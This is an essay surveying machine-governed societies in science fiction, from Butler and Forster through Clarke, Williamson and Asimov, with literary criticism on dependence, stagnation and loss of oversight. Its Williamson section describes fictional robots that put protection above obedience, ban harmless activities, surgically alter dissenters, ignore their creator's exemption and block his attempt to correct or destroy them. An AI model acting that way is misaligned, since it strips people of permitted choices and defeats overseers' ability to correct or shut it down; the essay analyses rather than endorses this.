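# Societies governed by AI in science fiction, from Multivac to the Culture

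## What it means for a machine to govern

Science fiction writers have imagined societies run by machines since at least 1909, when the English novelist E. M. Forster published "The Machine Stops". Later examples include Isaac Asimov's stories about a giant computer named Multivac and Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, an interstellar civilisation in which superintelligent machines run the ships and habitats. The machine is a tyrant in some of these works, but in many others it feeds people and keeps the peace, and the writer is interested in what people have given up in return.

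A governing machine is a fictional computer or artificial intelligence (AI) whose decisions determine how a whole society lives. It need not hold office, since a computer that only advises a president governs if in practice its advice is always followed. It doesn't need a robot's body either, and most governing machines lack one. Slocombe, in *Machine Visions* (2020), connects these bodiless AIs with an older way of describing society itself as a machine, which goes back at least to Thomas Carlyle's essay "Signs of the Times" (1829). The connection may explain why readers accept governing machines so easily, since timetables and tax codes already determine much of how people live without any one person having to want the result.

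### Forecast, schedule and command

A machine that governs by forecast predicts what will happen, and people act on the prediction. It gives no orders, but if its forecasts of harvests or elections are good enough, people who ignore them lose out to those who don't, so the predictions end up determining what people do. A machine that governs by schedule allots work, goods and time, deciding who does which job, how much cloth goes to which city and when the trains run. One that governs by command enforces its decisions through police, weapons or control of food and air. The defence computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) governs by command through its control of nuclear missiles.

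A computer's forecasts can become commands without anyone choosing that outcome. Suppose a computer predicts how much grain each town will need. The forecast becomes a schedule when mills plan their output around it, and a command when mills that depart from it get no grain, even though the computer's calculations haven't changed.

### Three parts of human agency

In stories like these, human agency is people's power to make choices about their own lives, to share in collective decisions, and to take back control from the machine. A person can have a great deal of the first power without having either of the others.

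A passenger on a cruise ship chooses her meals, her company and her bedtime, but not the route. If she disliked where the ship was heading, she could neither replace the captain nor steer. We wouldn't call her oppressed, because she agreed to the arrangement and in a fortnight she will be ashore, where she can vote and drive again. The arrangement looks different for someone born on board, who never agreed to it and may never go ashore.

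The power to take control back from a machine matters even to people who never expect to use it. A single vote among millions rarely changes anything, and most people today could not repair a power station, but other people can, and citizens can argue with those people, sue them or vote out whoever appointed them. Where a machine has taken over from all of them, private choice lasts only as long as the machine allows it. In practice, the power to take control back means oversight, which is people's ability to inspect, correct, overrule or shut down an AI system. People can lose oversight with no change in the law through dependence, when they can no longer live without the machine or repair it.

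### Robot revolts and human tyrannies

Two kinds of story are easy to confuse with stories about machine government. The first is the robot revolt, modelled on Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" and in which factory-made workers murder the natural humans. Nemenyi (2023) reads the play as an attack on people who had already made themselves into robots, since the characters who represent capital and the state have surrendered their souls. But the play's robots destroy human society instead of running it, so nobody is left whose daily life a machine could arrange.

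The second is the human tyranny that owns a good computer. The SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* entry treats all these separately. It describes the artificial brains of the early pulp magazines, which tended to go mad and turn on their makers, as in Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (1926); the mechanical minds that rule "more-or-less benignly" until people rebel; and the computers that human elites use to repress others, often with good intentions, as in D. G. Compton's *The Steel Crocodile* (1970) and John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). *AI Narratives* (2020), the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence collection that contains Slocombe's essay, likewise has one chapter on slavery and revolt and another on society and control.

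A rough test of whether a machine governs or is only a tyrant's tool is whether policy would change if the people in charge changed their minds. If it would not, the machine governs, whatever titles those people hold. Some books are hard to classify this way, because rulers who have consulted a machine for long enough may lose the ability to decide without it, and a computer that seizes power by force may then administer the peace.

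### Samuel Butler and the machines' attendants

The idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius". Its author was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who had settled in the colony. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, recounts that Butler had obtained *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving and had already published a dialogue about it in the same paper.

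Butler begins *Darwin Among the Machines* by arguing that machines had developed far faster than any plant or animal, from the simple lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. He proposes that usefulness to people improves machines much as natural selection improves living things, because people keep and refine whatever serves them best. People are also making machines more and more self-regulating, and Butler expects self-regulation to do for machines what intellect has done for humans.

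Machines can come to power this way without anyone making a mistake. Each new device is worth having, but each also needs people to fuel it, mend it and build its successor, so more and more people spend their working lives looking after machinery. The machines gain ground "day by day", and it is only a matter of time before they hold "the real supremacy".

Butler expects humans to be to the machines what the horse and the dog are to humans, and "probably better off" domesticated than wild. He thinks machines will treat people well out of self-interest rather than affection, as a farmer looks after cattle (though without the slaughter), because they need people to feed them, repair them and bring new ones into being. Butler also hints at a weakness in this argument. He notes that machines already help to make machines, and that they may one day reproduce without help because it is in people's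 interest to bring that about. The small, useful steps that led to this arrangement could therefore remove the machines' reason to treat people well.

Butler's letter ends with a call for war to the death, in which people should destroy every machine. To anyone who objects that this is impossible, he answers that the objection proves people are already enslaved and "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage".

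It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this argument, and its final step proves too much, since people can depend on something without taking orders from it. They could not give up farming either, but few would conclude that wheat governs them. Butler described very precisely how a population could become dependent on machines comfortably and by consent. His machines do not decide how anyone should live, as those of later writers do.

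Butler returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a traveller in an unknown country. He records in a preface that the newspaper letter was the first part of the book he wrote. Long ago, after a revolution, the Erewhonians did what the letter urged and destroyed most of their machinery. The traveller translates the treatise that persuaded them, the "Book of the Machines". Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, discussed the treatise in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He summed up its conceit as machines that cannot act for themselves and conquer mankind by using men as their organs. He admired this as a warning but added that Butler's remarks were figures of speech, since nobody in the 1870s understood how automata behave. Later fiction still took up the warning. In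 Frank Herbert's *Dune*, the ban on thinking machines follows a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad, a name that Sci Phi Journal explains as an allusion to Butler.

### Economic planning and the first computers

Decision-making became part of the idea of machine government partly through economics. During the Great Depression the American Howard Scott popularised technocracy, which the SF Encyclopedia's *Technocracy* entry defines as government solely by qualified experts. In the same decade economists argued over whether a socialist state could work out its own prices. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that the equilibrium of such an economy could be written as simultaneous equations, whose solution is the set of prices that balances supply and demand. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that no one could in practice solve thousands of equations at once.

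The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered them in the 1930s by proposing to set prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand, until the two matched. In "The Computer and the Market" (1967), he wrote that he could now put the equations on a computer and have the answer "in less than a second". On this view, the market was a computing device from before electronics, and a slow one that produced booms and slumps along the way.

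Lange did not think the computer could take over everything, because some economies would be too complex for any machine, consumers already bought their goods in markets, and computed forecasts would still need to be checked against what people actually bought. His method also requires an objective, a quantity to maximise, such as the growth of national income over a given period. The computer can find the plan that best serves this objective, but however fast it is, it cannot determine whether the objective is the right one. Ordinary people who have no part in choosing the objective therefore have little influence over the plan.

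Lange's second answer came too late to inspire the early stories, but others had begun to imagine machines that govern almost as soon as electronic computers existed. On 28 December 1948 *Le Monde* published an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, on Wiener's new book *Cybernetics*, under a headline about a future *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. In *La machine à gouverner*, Triclot (2010) calls it one of the first articles on the new calculators in the general press, written when there was hardly a true computer in the world and none in France. French readers therefore encountered these machines as a political matter from the start.

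In the text that Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints, Dubarle starts with modest abilities, reporting that a machine could calculate the path of a shell in thirty seconds, while a skilled human needed at least two days. Anti-aircraft equipment already predicted where a pilot would fly, and a machine for running a postal bank seemed feasible. He then asks why a machine could not also gather figures on production, markets and opinion, predict what people would do, and pick the most favourable response.

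In the passage that Wiener quotes, Dubarle borrows from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A governing machine would make the state the best-informed player in every game. The state could then rule by forecast instead of command, confronting anyone else with a choice between ruin and "planned co-operation" without using violence.

Dubarle doubted that a governing machine would come soon, because people react to each result and so keep changing the rules of the human game. He cited the Gallup poll's failure to predict the American presidential election of 1948. A UNIVAC computer did better four years later, on live television. Dubarle thought people could become predictable enough only through widespread ignorance, which skilled players could exploit, or through enough good will for the many to leave their decisions to a few. A good deal of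 later fiction takes up one of these two conditions.

Wiener feared the machine's owners more than the machine itself. He replied that it was far too crude to take control of humanity, but that a person or a group could use it to tighten their hold on everyone else. He saw bureaus, armies and corporations as already machines of a sort, with people for parts. He also thought that even honest owners would face a difficulty. A decision-making machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions literally, like a fairy-tale charm that grants a wish in a way that ruins the person who made it. One that can learn will not necessarily decide as its makers would have. He argued that people should examine how either kind works before they let it direct their conduct.

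He was confident that no machine would rule by itself because the machines of his day could not "yet" cope with the variety of human situations. A novelist can simply imagine a machine that can. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the building of ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, awakened science fiction writers to computers in the late 1940s. Forster had written about the theme decades earlier, but ENIAC made such a machine seem nearer.

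### Four questions for every story

A governing machine may set only the price of bread, or it may also choose people's jobs, spouses and dates of death. The decisions it makes usually show whether it works by forecast, schedule or command.

In Butler's account, the machine gains power through a long series of conveniences. In other stories, people hand power over in an emergency, or the machine takes it.

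People governed by a machine may lose any of the three parts of agency. Some writers add another loss, stagnation, in which a society stops changing, exploring or inventing, even if no individual feels it.

Stories of machine rule differ in who, if anyone, can reverse it. The inhabitants may do it themselves, but often an outsider intervenes, and sometimes the machine just breaks down. In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), published under the name Don A. Stuart, the machine ends its own rule. It has provided for humanity so generously that people are in danger of stagnating, so it says goodbye and leaves. People regain control of their lives only because the machine decided, once again, what was good for them.

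## Sealed cities: "The Machine Stops" and The City and the Stars

In Forster's "The Machine Stops", which first appeared in *The Oxford and Cambridge Review*, a machine keeps nearly the whole human race alive. It wears out, whereas Campbell's machine leaves on purpose, and the people inside it die because nobody knows how to repair it. Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956) takes place in a city whose computer has kept everything in perfect repair for a billion years. Both societies suffer from dependence and stagnation, but Forster's plot centers on dependence and Clarke's on stagnation.

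### Life in the cells

The story, which Forster reprinted in *The Eternal Moment, and Other Stories* (1928), opens in a six-sided underground room where a woman named Vashti lives with an armchair and a reading desk. Buttons bring her food, music, clothes, hot baths and literature, and a medical apparatus drops from the ceiling when her doctor hears that she is unwell. She knows several thousand people and gives ten-minute lectures on the history of music to audiences who never leave their own rooms. People all over the earth live in identical rooms, and "the Machine" is the system that supplies and connects them.

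Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, calls her on a kind of videophone and asks her to visit him. She doesn't see the point, because she can see him already. She thinks he may look sad but can't be sure, since the Machine conveys only a general idea of a face, which people decided long ago was good enough.

Vashti has plenty of small choices, but she can't have the smaller bed she wants, because beds are the same size everywhere and a second size would mean altering much of the Machine. She has no say in larger matters. The Machine assigns people their rooms, public nurseries bring up the children, and a Central Committee decides who may become a parent. Babies are inspected at birth, and those who seem likely to grow unusually strong are killed. Vashti sometimes asks for euthanasia after a lecture goes badly, and the Machine refuses because deaths may not outnumber births.

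The Machine governs by schedule, but it can punish disobedience with Homelessness, which means expulsion to the surface, where the air kills. It needs no executioner because it can kill people by no longer supplying them with air. The bones of people expelled after a Great Rebellion still lie around the exits. Seegert (2010), in *Technology and the Fleshly Interface in Forster's "The Machine Stops"*, compares the Machine to an iron lung and quotes the critic Gorman Beauchamp's phrase for its power, "sovereignty through dependency".

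The story is less clear about who gives the orders. The Central Committee publishes the Book of the Machine, a manual listing which button to press in any contingency. Vashti kisses her copy when she thinks nobody is looking. But the narrator does not always distinguish the Committee from the Machine. When the Committee refuses Kuno's request to be a father, the narrator explains that the Machine did not want to pass on his type. Nothing in the story shows the Machine thinking, but it still governs, because the Committee only announces changes that some "invincible pressure" has already made certain. The narrator thinks the Committee's members no more caused those changes than kings once caused wars.

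Kuno wants to see the stars from the ground. Instead of applying for a permit and a respirator, he finds his own way out, which shocks Vashti far more than the trip itself. He is so weak that he first has to train by pacing the railway platform and holding his pillow at arm's length. He then climbs a ventilation shaft left from the days when workmen still breathed the outer air, and comes out among the low hills of Wessex.

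The Mending Apparatus repairs faults in the Machine and looks to Kuno like a mass of long white worms. It closes the hole he made and drags him back underground with the loose ferns and brushwood, as if he were debris too. Kuno says that a woman living on the surface came to help him and that one of the worms killed her. Vashti concludes that he is mad.

### Second-hand ideas and a new religion

Some years later respirators disappear, and people can no longer lawfully visit the surface. Seegert treats this as a measure against rebels like Kuno. The narrator describes a less deliberate change, since most people already thought such trips vulgar and useless. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer reach their subject matter, until they find that a lecture on the sea is just as well received when they compile it from older lectures. One celebrated speaker warns his listeners against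 first-hand ideas and recommends learning about the French Revolution through a chain of eight intermediaries.

This joke about academics also applies to safety, because people who never look at anything for themselves can't check what they read in the Book. The Book lists the official exits as the only way out, but Kuno has already left by another route.

Worship returns at about the same time. People had long taken private comfort in handling the Book. Now they pray openly, some to the lifts, others to the video plates or the Mending Apparatus. In theory everyone still agrees that humans made the Machine. They avoid the word "religion", but anyone who won't accept a minimum creed called "undenominational Mechanism" risks Homelessness. Jonsson (2012), in *Man is the Measure*, observes that an incomplete survival handbook can be useful but becomes fatal when people treat it as complete and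 dismiss every other source.

### How the Machine stops

By this time the people who understood the whole Machine are dead. They left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion, but the better anyone knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. People serve the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", and no one can control it as a whole, however well each worker does his job.

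The trouble starts when Vashti hears gasping sighs in her favourite symphonies. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to deal with them shortly. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it takes no personal complaints and that she must go through the committee she is complaining about. That committee refuses to tell her whether anyone else has complained, so she can't find out from it whether the problem affects only her. After a while she accepts the sigh as part of the tune. Other people get used to mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bathwater and bad rhymes from the poetry machine.

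One day the beds fail to appear anywhere in the world, and people can't get used to going without sleep. They suspect that somebody is meddling with the Machine to make himself king. Then the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Every earlier fault seemed temporary because something would eventually fix it, but nothing exists to mend the Mending Apparatus. The news calms people, though it ought to terrify them. The celebrated lecturer urges them to wait patiently for the Apparatus to recover, and his audience applauds.

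The light dims and the air turns foul. People talk wildly of a provisional dictatorship, and the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to learn the workings of the central power station in France. Then the communication system fails without warning, and the hum that everyone has heard since birth stops. The silence alone kills thousands. Vashti's door still opens, because its simple hinge doesn't need the power station, but she sees a crowd screaming and fighting in the tunnel and shuts it again. When she finally gets out, she finds Kuno dying in the dark. He tells her that people still live on the surface. He also says that nobody will ever start the Machine again because humanity has learnt its lesson, but Forster gives readers no particular reason to share that confidence.

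Over many generations, and without being conquered, the people in "The Machine Stops" lost the skill to repair the Machine and the strength to live without it. At each step, most of them gave up only things they had already stopped wanting. The Machine's rulers once crushed a rebellion and still threaten dissenters, but by the end there is no tyrant whose overthrow would help. A few competent engineers might have prevented the disaster. The SF Encyclopedia's *Forster, E M* entry attributes the stoppage to accumulated entropy. That partly explains the disaster, since every machine wears out, but this one's failure kills its users because they have no mechanics and nowhere else to go.

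Forster's narrator draws a broader moral, that civilisation was a garment people wove for themselves, heavenly as long as they could take it off at will, and that it has strangled them. Jonsson objects that nobody could ever take it off, since humans have needed tools to survive for far longer than the story's "centuries of wrong". Jonsson thinks the mistake was to adapt to a single sealed and inflexible environment while forgetting that it sat inside a larger one. Kuno's training supports this. He builds up enough muscle to climb out in a fairly short time, so his neighbours must stay underground at least as much because of custom as because of biology. Jonsson's version is also more useful than the narrator's, because it allows remedies short of giving up machinery, such as keeping the respirators.

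Mitrulescu (2026), in *Against the Machine*, reads the story as about domination as well as dependence, and argues that the same hierarchical reasoning is used to justify exploiting both nature and women. The control of births fits this reading, as does the narrator's remark that humanity had exploited nature's riches too far. The collapse fits less well, because the Machine stops through bad maintenance, and Forster never shows it running short of anything.

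### Which of Wells's heavens?

Forster later called the story "a reaction to one of the earlier heavens of H.G. Wells" in the introduction to his *Collected Short Stories*, quoted in LitCharts' *The Machine Stops*. Kohn (1996), in *The Machine Stops*, quotes a more combative version that calls it a "counterblast". Neither version names a book, and commentators disagree about which one he meant. The SF Encyclopedia identifies it as *A Modern Utopia* (1905), Wells's picture of a rational world state. Glenn (2019), in *Best 1909 Adventures (7)*, picks *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899), whose Londoners live in a vast layered city.

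*A Modern Utopia* seems likelier, since the earlier book's London, with its oppressed labourers, is hardly a heaven. Wells's utopians leave the drudgery to machines and travel freely across a unified world. Forster's narrator appears to answer that hope directly, saying that rapid travel made Peking just like Shrewsbury, so people saw no reason to visit either and came to think that a transport system should bring things to people instead of people to things.

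### Diaspar, the city that cannot wear out

Clarke imagined a machine that, unlike Forster's, can repair itself forever. He published a first version, *Against the Fall of Night*, in the magazine *Startling Stories* in November 1948, then rewrote it completely, partly to use what he had learned about information processing. In the rewritten novel, *The City and the Stars*, stored information preserves the city of Diaspar.

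Diaspar stands on a desert Earth that has lost its oceans. Its Memory Banks store a pattern of every street and building, and its Central Computer keeps the real city matched to that pattern, down to the molecules, as TV Tropes notes. Forster's Mending Apparatus could itself break, but Diaspar's machines have no moving parts, and anything that starts to decay returns to its recorded shape.

The Memory Banks store the citizens too. A person walks out of the Hall of Creation with an almost adult body, lives for about a thousand years, chooses which memories to keep and walks back in to wait for another life, perhaps a hundred thousand years later. Only a small fraction of the population is awake at any time, and the mixture keeps changing. Jeserac, tutor to the young hero Alvin, believes this gives people immortality without stagnation. His defence is clever, but each new mixture is drawn from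 the same stored people. Centauri Dreams' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2013) calls the place a "high-tech monument to stasis", but also stresses how beautiful Clarke makes it.

The citizens of Diaspar are healthy and rich in art and games, and they never leave. *Best Adventures of 1956 (9)* (Glenn, 2016) describes a culture that encourages incuriosity and terror. Upbringing is only part of the explanation, because the founders also shaped the citizens' minds so that most can hardly think about going outside. In *The City and the Stars*, Alvin finds a place from which he can see the desert and the stars, but nobody else in Diaspar can bear to look (Gaydosik, 2019). People also believe a legend that humanity once ruled the stars until Invaders drove it back to Earth, which strengthens their fear.

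Alvin learns that the legend is false. Most of humanity's great civilisation left the galaxy by choice, while Diaspar's founders stayed behind and shut out a universe that frightened them. Unlike Forster's people, who drifted into their cells, the founders designed Diaspar as a refuge and made sure their descendants would like it.

### The Jester, the Uniques and Lys

The founders did not entirely trust their own design, so they built some disturbance into it. One source is the Jester, a man named Khedron, who is allowed to play pranks and upset routines. TTRPBC's *Novel Review* compares him to the sand in an oyster. His small doses of disorder probably help the city stay as it is by giving people a little novelty without changing anything important.

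Alvin is a more serious threat to the city. He is a Unique, a person with no previous lives, and he lacks the fear of open space. Gaydosik counts only fifteen Uniques in a billion years. Worlds Without End's *The City and the Stars* explains that the designers programmed Uniques into the system so that Diaspar might one day break out of its isolation and discover its origins.

Khedron the Jester helps Alvin search the city's stored past for an exit, and Alvin finds a forgotten underground transport line. Khedron then loses his nerve, because he enjoys disturbing Diaspar but does not want it to change. He later retreats into the Memory Banks, hoping to sleep until the trouble has passed.

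The line takes Alvin to Lys, a country of villages whose people read minds, raise children and die. Worlds Without End describes it as a democratic farming society that has given up machines, which is a little overstated, since its people still use vehicles. Lys matters to the plot because it shows that humans can live well outside Diaspar. Forster shows such people only briefly, through the woman Kuno meets on the surface.

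But Lys has closed itself off as well. Its leaders don't want a flood of visitors from Diaspar, and they tell Alvin that he must either stay or go home without his memories of Lys. Clarke doesn't blame stagnation entirely on the computer. The people of Lys have stopped exploring even without a computer, out of much the same fear as the people of Diaspar, where the computer makes that fear last for a billion years.

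Alvin slips away with the help of an ancient robot whose dead master ordered it to keep its secrets until certain "Great Ones" returned. Back in Diaspar, he asks the Central Computer to release the robot from this order. The computer stages an illusion of the Great Ones' arrival, which seems to fulfill the robot's condition, and Alvin gains access to a buried starship. The computer could easily have refused, but it helps him because the founders' design includes people like Alvin and its job is to carry out that design.

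### Breakdown and permanence

Diaspar's people depend on their machine even more than Vashti does on hers, since it stores their future lives as well as supplying their air. This dependence does no visible harm because the computer never fails. Vashti's world is also stagnant, with lectures based on other lectures, but its failing air supply soon becomes the more urgent problem.

This difference changes the argument against living in such a place. Someone who enjoys Vashti's life can still see the danger of relying on a system that nobody understands. A citizen of Diaspar runs no such risk, so Clarke has to show that a safe, pleasant and endless life can lack something. He rests his case on curiosity, which Glenn identifies as the quality Clarke thought makes people human. A citizen's contentment without curiosity is poor evidence that life in Diaspar is good for her, because the founders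 arranged for her not to miss it.

Kuno can reach the surface but can't change anything below it, and the Machine rules until it fails. Alvin, by contrast, changes Diaspar while its computer is working perfectly. He is from the city himself, unlike the starship crews who free computer-run planets in *Star Trek*, although he needs what he learns in Lys and among the stars.

### Is Alvin's freedom his own?

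If the founders planned for Uniques, Alvin may be obeying them when he thinks he is defying them. He didn't choose to be fearless, but nobody chooses the causes of their own character, and the founders interfered less with his character than with his neighbours', since they left out the fear. They also couldn't have known what he would find. Fourteen earlier Uniques didn't open the city, so being a Unique can't by itself have determined what he would do.

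But the founders didn't need any particular Unique to succeed, as long as one eventually did, just as a casino can leave every hand to chance and still count on its profit. Their plan could govern the city's future without governing Alvin's choices. If so, he is free in his own life even though he is useful to them.

The people of Diaspar have less clearly taken back control. The computer lets Alvin succeed, and his fellow citizens never vote on whether they want him to. The city's long-dead founders decided both that people should stay inside and that somebody might one day let them out. Jeserac's case is more hopeful because he allows the telepaths of Lys to treat his fear through a guided dream, and afterwards he can stand in the open air. Alvin never had that fear, so Jeserac may have the better claim to have freed himself.

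## Machines built to protect people: "With Folded Hands" and "The Evitable Conflict"

Diaspar's founders made people safe by designing both a city and citizens who would enjoy it. Two stories from the American magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* begin instead with ordinary people and machines whose makers gave them a duty to prevent harm to humans. This duty ruins human life in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), but in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) it ends war and famine, and the character who understands it best thinks the result may be wonderful.

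John W. Campbell, who wrote "The Machine", edited both stories. Moskowitz recounts in *Doorway Into Time* (1966), an anthology that reprints Williamson's story, that Campbell pressed his writers to work out how inventions would change everyday life and institutions. His readers already knew Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires robots to obey people unless that would break the First, and the Third requires them to protect themselves unless that would break either of the others. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, dates the first explicit statement of the Laws to Asimov's "Runaround" (1942). He argues that Williamson looked at Asimov's benevolent robots from a different angle, without going back to the murderous kind.

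### The humanoids' directive

Underhill, the hero of "With Folded Hands", has a failing business in a small town called Two Rivers. He sells household androids that need slow, careful orders and still spill soup. Walking home one day, he finds a new shop staffed by small black machines called humanoids. A sign in the window gives their motto, which they call the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." Astounding Science Fiction (1947) printed the story under a tagline warning that it was good to serve and obey mankind, but that protecting mankind meant destroying it. One enormous brain, the Central, controls all the humanoids from a distant planet named Wing IV.

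The humanoids take over Two Rivers through ordinary commerce. Every household gets a free trial, and anyone who signs over all their property gets the full service. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid tells him he needn't work any more. The bank, impressed by the newcomers' large deposit, refuses Underhill another loan, and soon humanoids are standing at the bank's own windows and filing for his bankruptcy. The judges and lawyers already have humanoid assistants. Underhill loses the business without ever signing. His wife, Aurora, accepted the free trial, and at first the humanoid in their kitchen says it can leave only if she asks. Later, when she weeps and wants to be rid of it, it replies that its function is to serve all men forever.

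The last four words of the motto account for nearly everything the humanoids take away.

| What people lose | The harm it might cause |
|---|---|
| Driving | Accidents |
| Cooking and needlework | Burns and cuts |
| Working the bath taps | Someone might drown himself |
| Opening a window | Someone might fall or jump |
| Wooden toy blocks | Hard edges and splinters |
| Novels | Their characters are unhappy and in danger |
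| Sweets | Slight overweight shortens life |
| Laboratory science | Laboratories can produce new dangers |

The humanoids cite real dangers, such as drowning in the bath. But a person deciding whether to drive weighs the small chance of a crash against the pleasure of the trip, while the humanoids consider only the crash. Because they give no weight to an activity's value to the person, any risk, however small, is enough for them to justify a ban, and the list of bans has no natural end. The humanoids can also do almost any job more safely than a person can, so nobody has to accept a risk to get the job done.

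People's orders can't limit the list, because in practice the humanoids put guarding people above obeying them. The humanoids also count unhappiness as a harm, which is why they take away the novels. People deprived of everything they enjoy are miserable, but the humanoids treat the misery with drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery rather than limiting the list. They say they cannot injure anyone except to prevent a greater injury to somebody else, so they evidently don't think of the surgery as an injury.

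Underhill's eleven-year-old daughter, Gay, wanted to be a great musician. The humanoids let her play the violin and teach her very well, but she gives it up because she will never play as well as they do. A more permissive directive could have given Aurora back her kitchen knives without helping Gay. Gay's despair isn't inevitable, since people still play chess although computers have long beaten the best of them. But chess players can play against each other, and chess is rarely the only thing they had hoped to be good at.

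### Sledge locks himself out

Aurora's new lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. On Wing IV, his research had accidentally led to a weapon that wrecked every continent. He resolved to build machines that nobody could use for war or crime. Politicians and adventurers wanted unrestricted machines to help them loot other planets. To stop them, he hid on a dead island and designed the Central to protect its directive from human interference. This was a sensible precaution after what he had seen, but it also meant that nobody could correct a mistake in the directive.

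Sledge learned of the mistake from a man who crossed burning lava to shoot him. The humanoids caught the man and operated on him, and when Sledge next saw him he was smiling foolishly and whispering that he liked the humanoids. Sledge then toured the planet and found people living as "pampered prisoners" with nothing left to do. He tried to change the directive so that people could take risks and bear the consequences. Years earlier he had exempted himself from the humanoids' control, so that they could not touch him or limit his freedom unless he asked. They ignored the exemption as soon as he tried to reach the crucial relays, and they expelled him from the planet.

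Sledge had protected the directive from people who might misuse it, but he had not planned for the directive itself being flawed. It is hard to guard against both, because any method that lets a well-meaning designer correct the directive could also let a warlord change it. He might have required many people to agree to any change, but he was alone on his island and had stopped trusting anybody.

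Sledge and Underhill build a weapon in the apartment over Underhill's garage, meant to fuse the hydrogen in Wing IV's seas and destroy the Central from 109 light years away. They fire it and nothing happens. The humanoids have shielded the Central, using what they learned from the would-be assassin's equipment. They have known about the weapon all along, and let Sledge finish it because they will eventually need the new energy source and are not creative enough to invent it themselves.

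Sledge collapses and gives up his exemption. The next day he is cheerful. According to the Writing Atlas summary of *With Folded Hands*, the humanoids say a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator. On the drive home, Underhill sits with his hands folded because he has nothing else to do with them, and he assures his own attendant that everything is wonderful so that it won't operate on him too.

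### Where Williamson got the idea

Williamson explained the origin of "With Folded Hands" to McCaffery in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991). He wrote it just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made him and many others fear that well-meant inventions could end in disaster. He had also been working on a fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand heat, radiation and heavy gravity that would kill a man. From this he drew the theme, recorded in his notes, that a perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive.

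Much later, Williamson found another source for the story in his childhood. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the Sierra Madre of Mexico, where his mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers. His father built a crib, and his mother kept him in it longer than he could bear. This, he said, gave him "a deep seated distrust of benevolent protection". He had been through two periods of psychoanalysis by the time he wrote the story, and people who have been in analysis are likely to look for causes in early childhood, so the bomb is probably the safer explanation. But the crib fits the mood of the story better. The scorpions were a real danger, and he couldn't hate his mother for protecting him. Underhill has similar difficulty hating the humanoids, who never show him any malice.

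### The sequel's disputed ending

Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands" without consulting Campbell, but Campbell influenced the sequel. Campbell had become interested in Joseph Rhine's experiments at Duke University on telepathy and similar powers, and he suggested that people might develop such powers and use them against the humanoids. The sequel ran in *Astounding* in 1948 and appeared as a book, *The Humanoids*, in 1949.

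Williamson still half believed that nothing could stop a perfect machine. He had planned for the humanoids to learn the mental powers themselves and brainwash everyone, so that the novel ended in tragedy, told from the point of view of people who only thought they were happy.

Williamson remembered about fifty newspaper reviews of *The Humanoids*, no two of which understood the ending in the same way. Kirkus Reviews finds the novel more hopeful than the original story. Prometheus (2007), a libertarian newsletter, calls it an appeal for freedom at any cost, though its reviewer thinks the shorter work may be more powerful. Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, leaves open whether the book's apparent approval of the humanoids is sincere or as grim as the end of George Orwell's *1984*. Williamson himself found the ending unsatisfactory and tried another in *The Humanoid Touch* (1980).

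Some of the confusion is inherent in the subject. Once a machine can alter people's minds, a character who says he is content may be well off or may only have had his mind altered, and a novel told from his point of view gives the reader no other account to check his against.

### Four Machines and some small errors

"The Evitable Conflict", which the Deseret News says is set in 2052, concerns four enormous computers called Machines. In *I, Robot*, Asimov divides the Earth into Eastern, Tropic, European and Northern Regions, and each region's Machine plans its economy. The Machines govern through forecasts and schedules, with no police and no need to give orders. People follow their advice because it is good, and the world no longer has unemployment, shortages or war.

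No human can check the Machines' workings. Mathematicians designed an artificial brain, used it to help design a more complicated one, and repeated the process, reaching the Machines after ten such steps. Vincent Silver, the manufacturer's research director, says that the Machines correct themselves and that an error in their circuits is impossible, but he cannot inspect them to make sure.

Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small problems that shouldn't be happening at all. World Steel has overproduced by 20,000 long tons. The mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are producing too little, the Mexican Canal is two months late, and a hydroponics plant at Tientsin in China is laying off workers. When Byerley gives a Machine the steel figures and asks it to explain the surplus, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

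Byerley visits the officials who run the regions. In Shanghai, Ching Hso-lin assures him that waste is less than a tenth of one per cent of turnover. Byerley points out that it used to be nearer a thousandth of one per cent. Ching blames complexity, because the East's yeast industry has grown twentyfold in a decade. He also mentions Rama Vrasayana, whose iodine plant failed after the Machine allowed a more efficient one to open in the same city and never warned him to modernise.

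Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, explains that the canal is late because of a cave-in. The engineer, Francisco Villafranca, had apparently used the wrong figures. Villafranca swore that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time, and he resigned when his superiors offered him a lesser job.

In Ottawa, Hiram Mackenzie tells Byerley why nobody could have misled a Machine with false data. The Machine would reject a report that Iowa's average July temperature was 57 degrees Fahrenheit, because the figure would conflict with its other data. It would accept a false figure only if that figure were consistent with all the rest.

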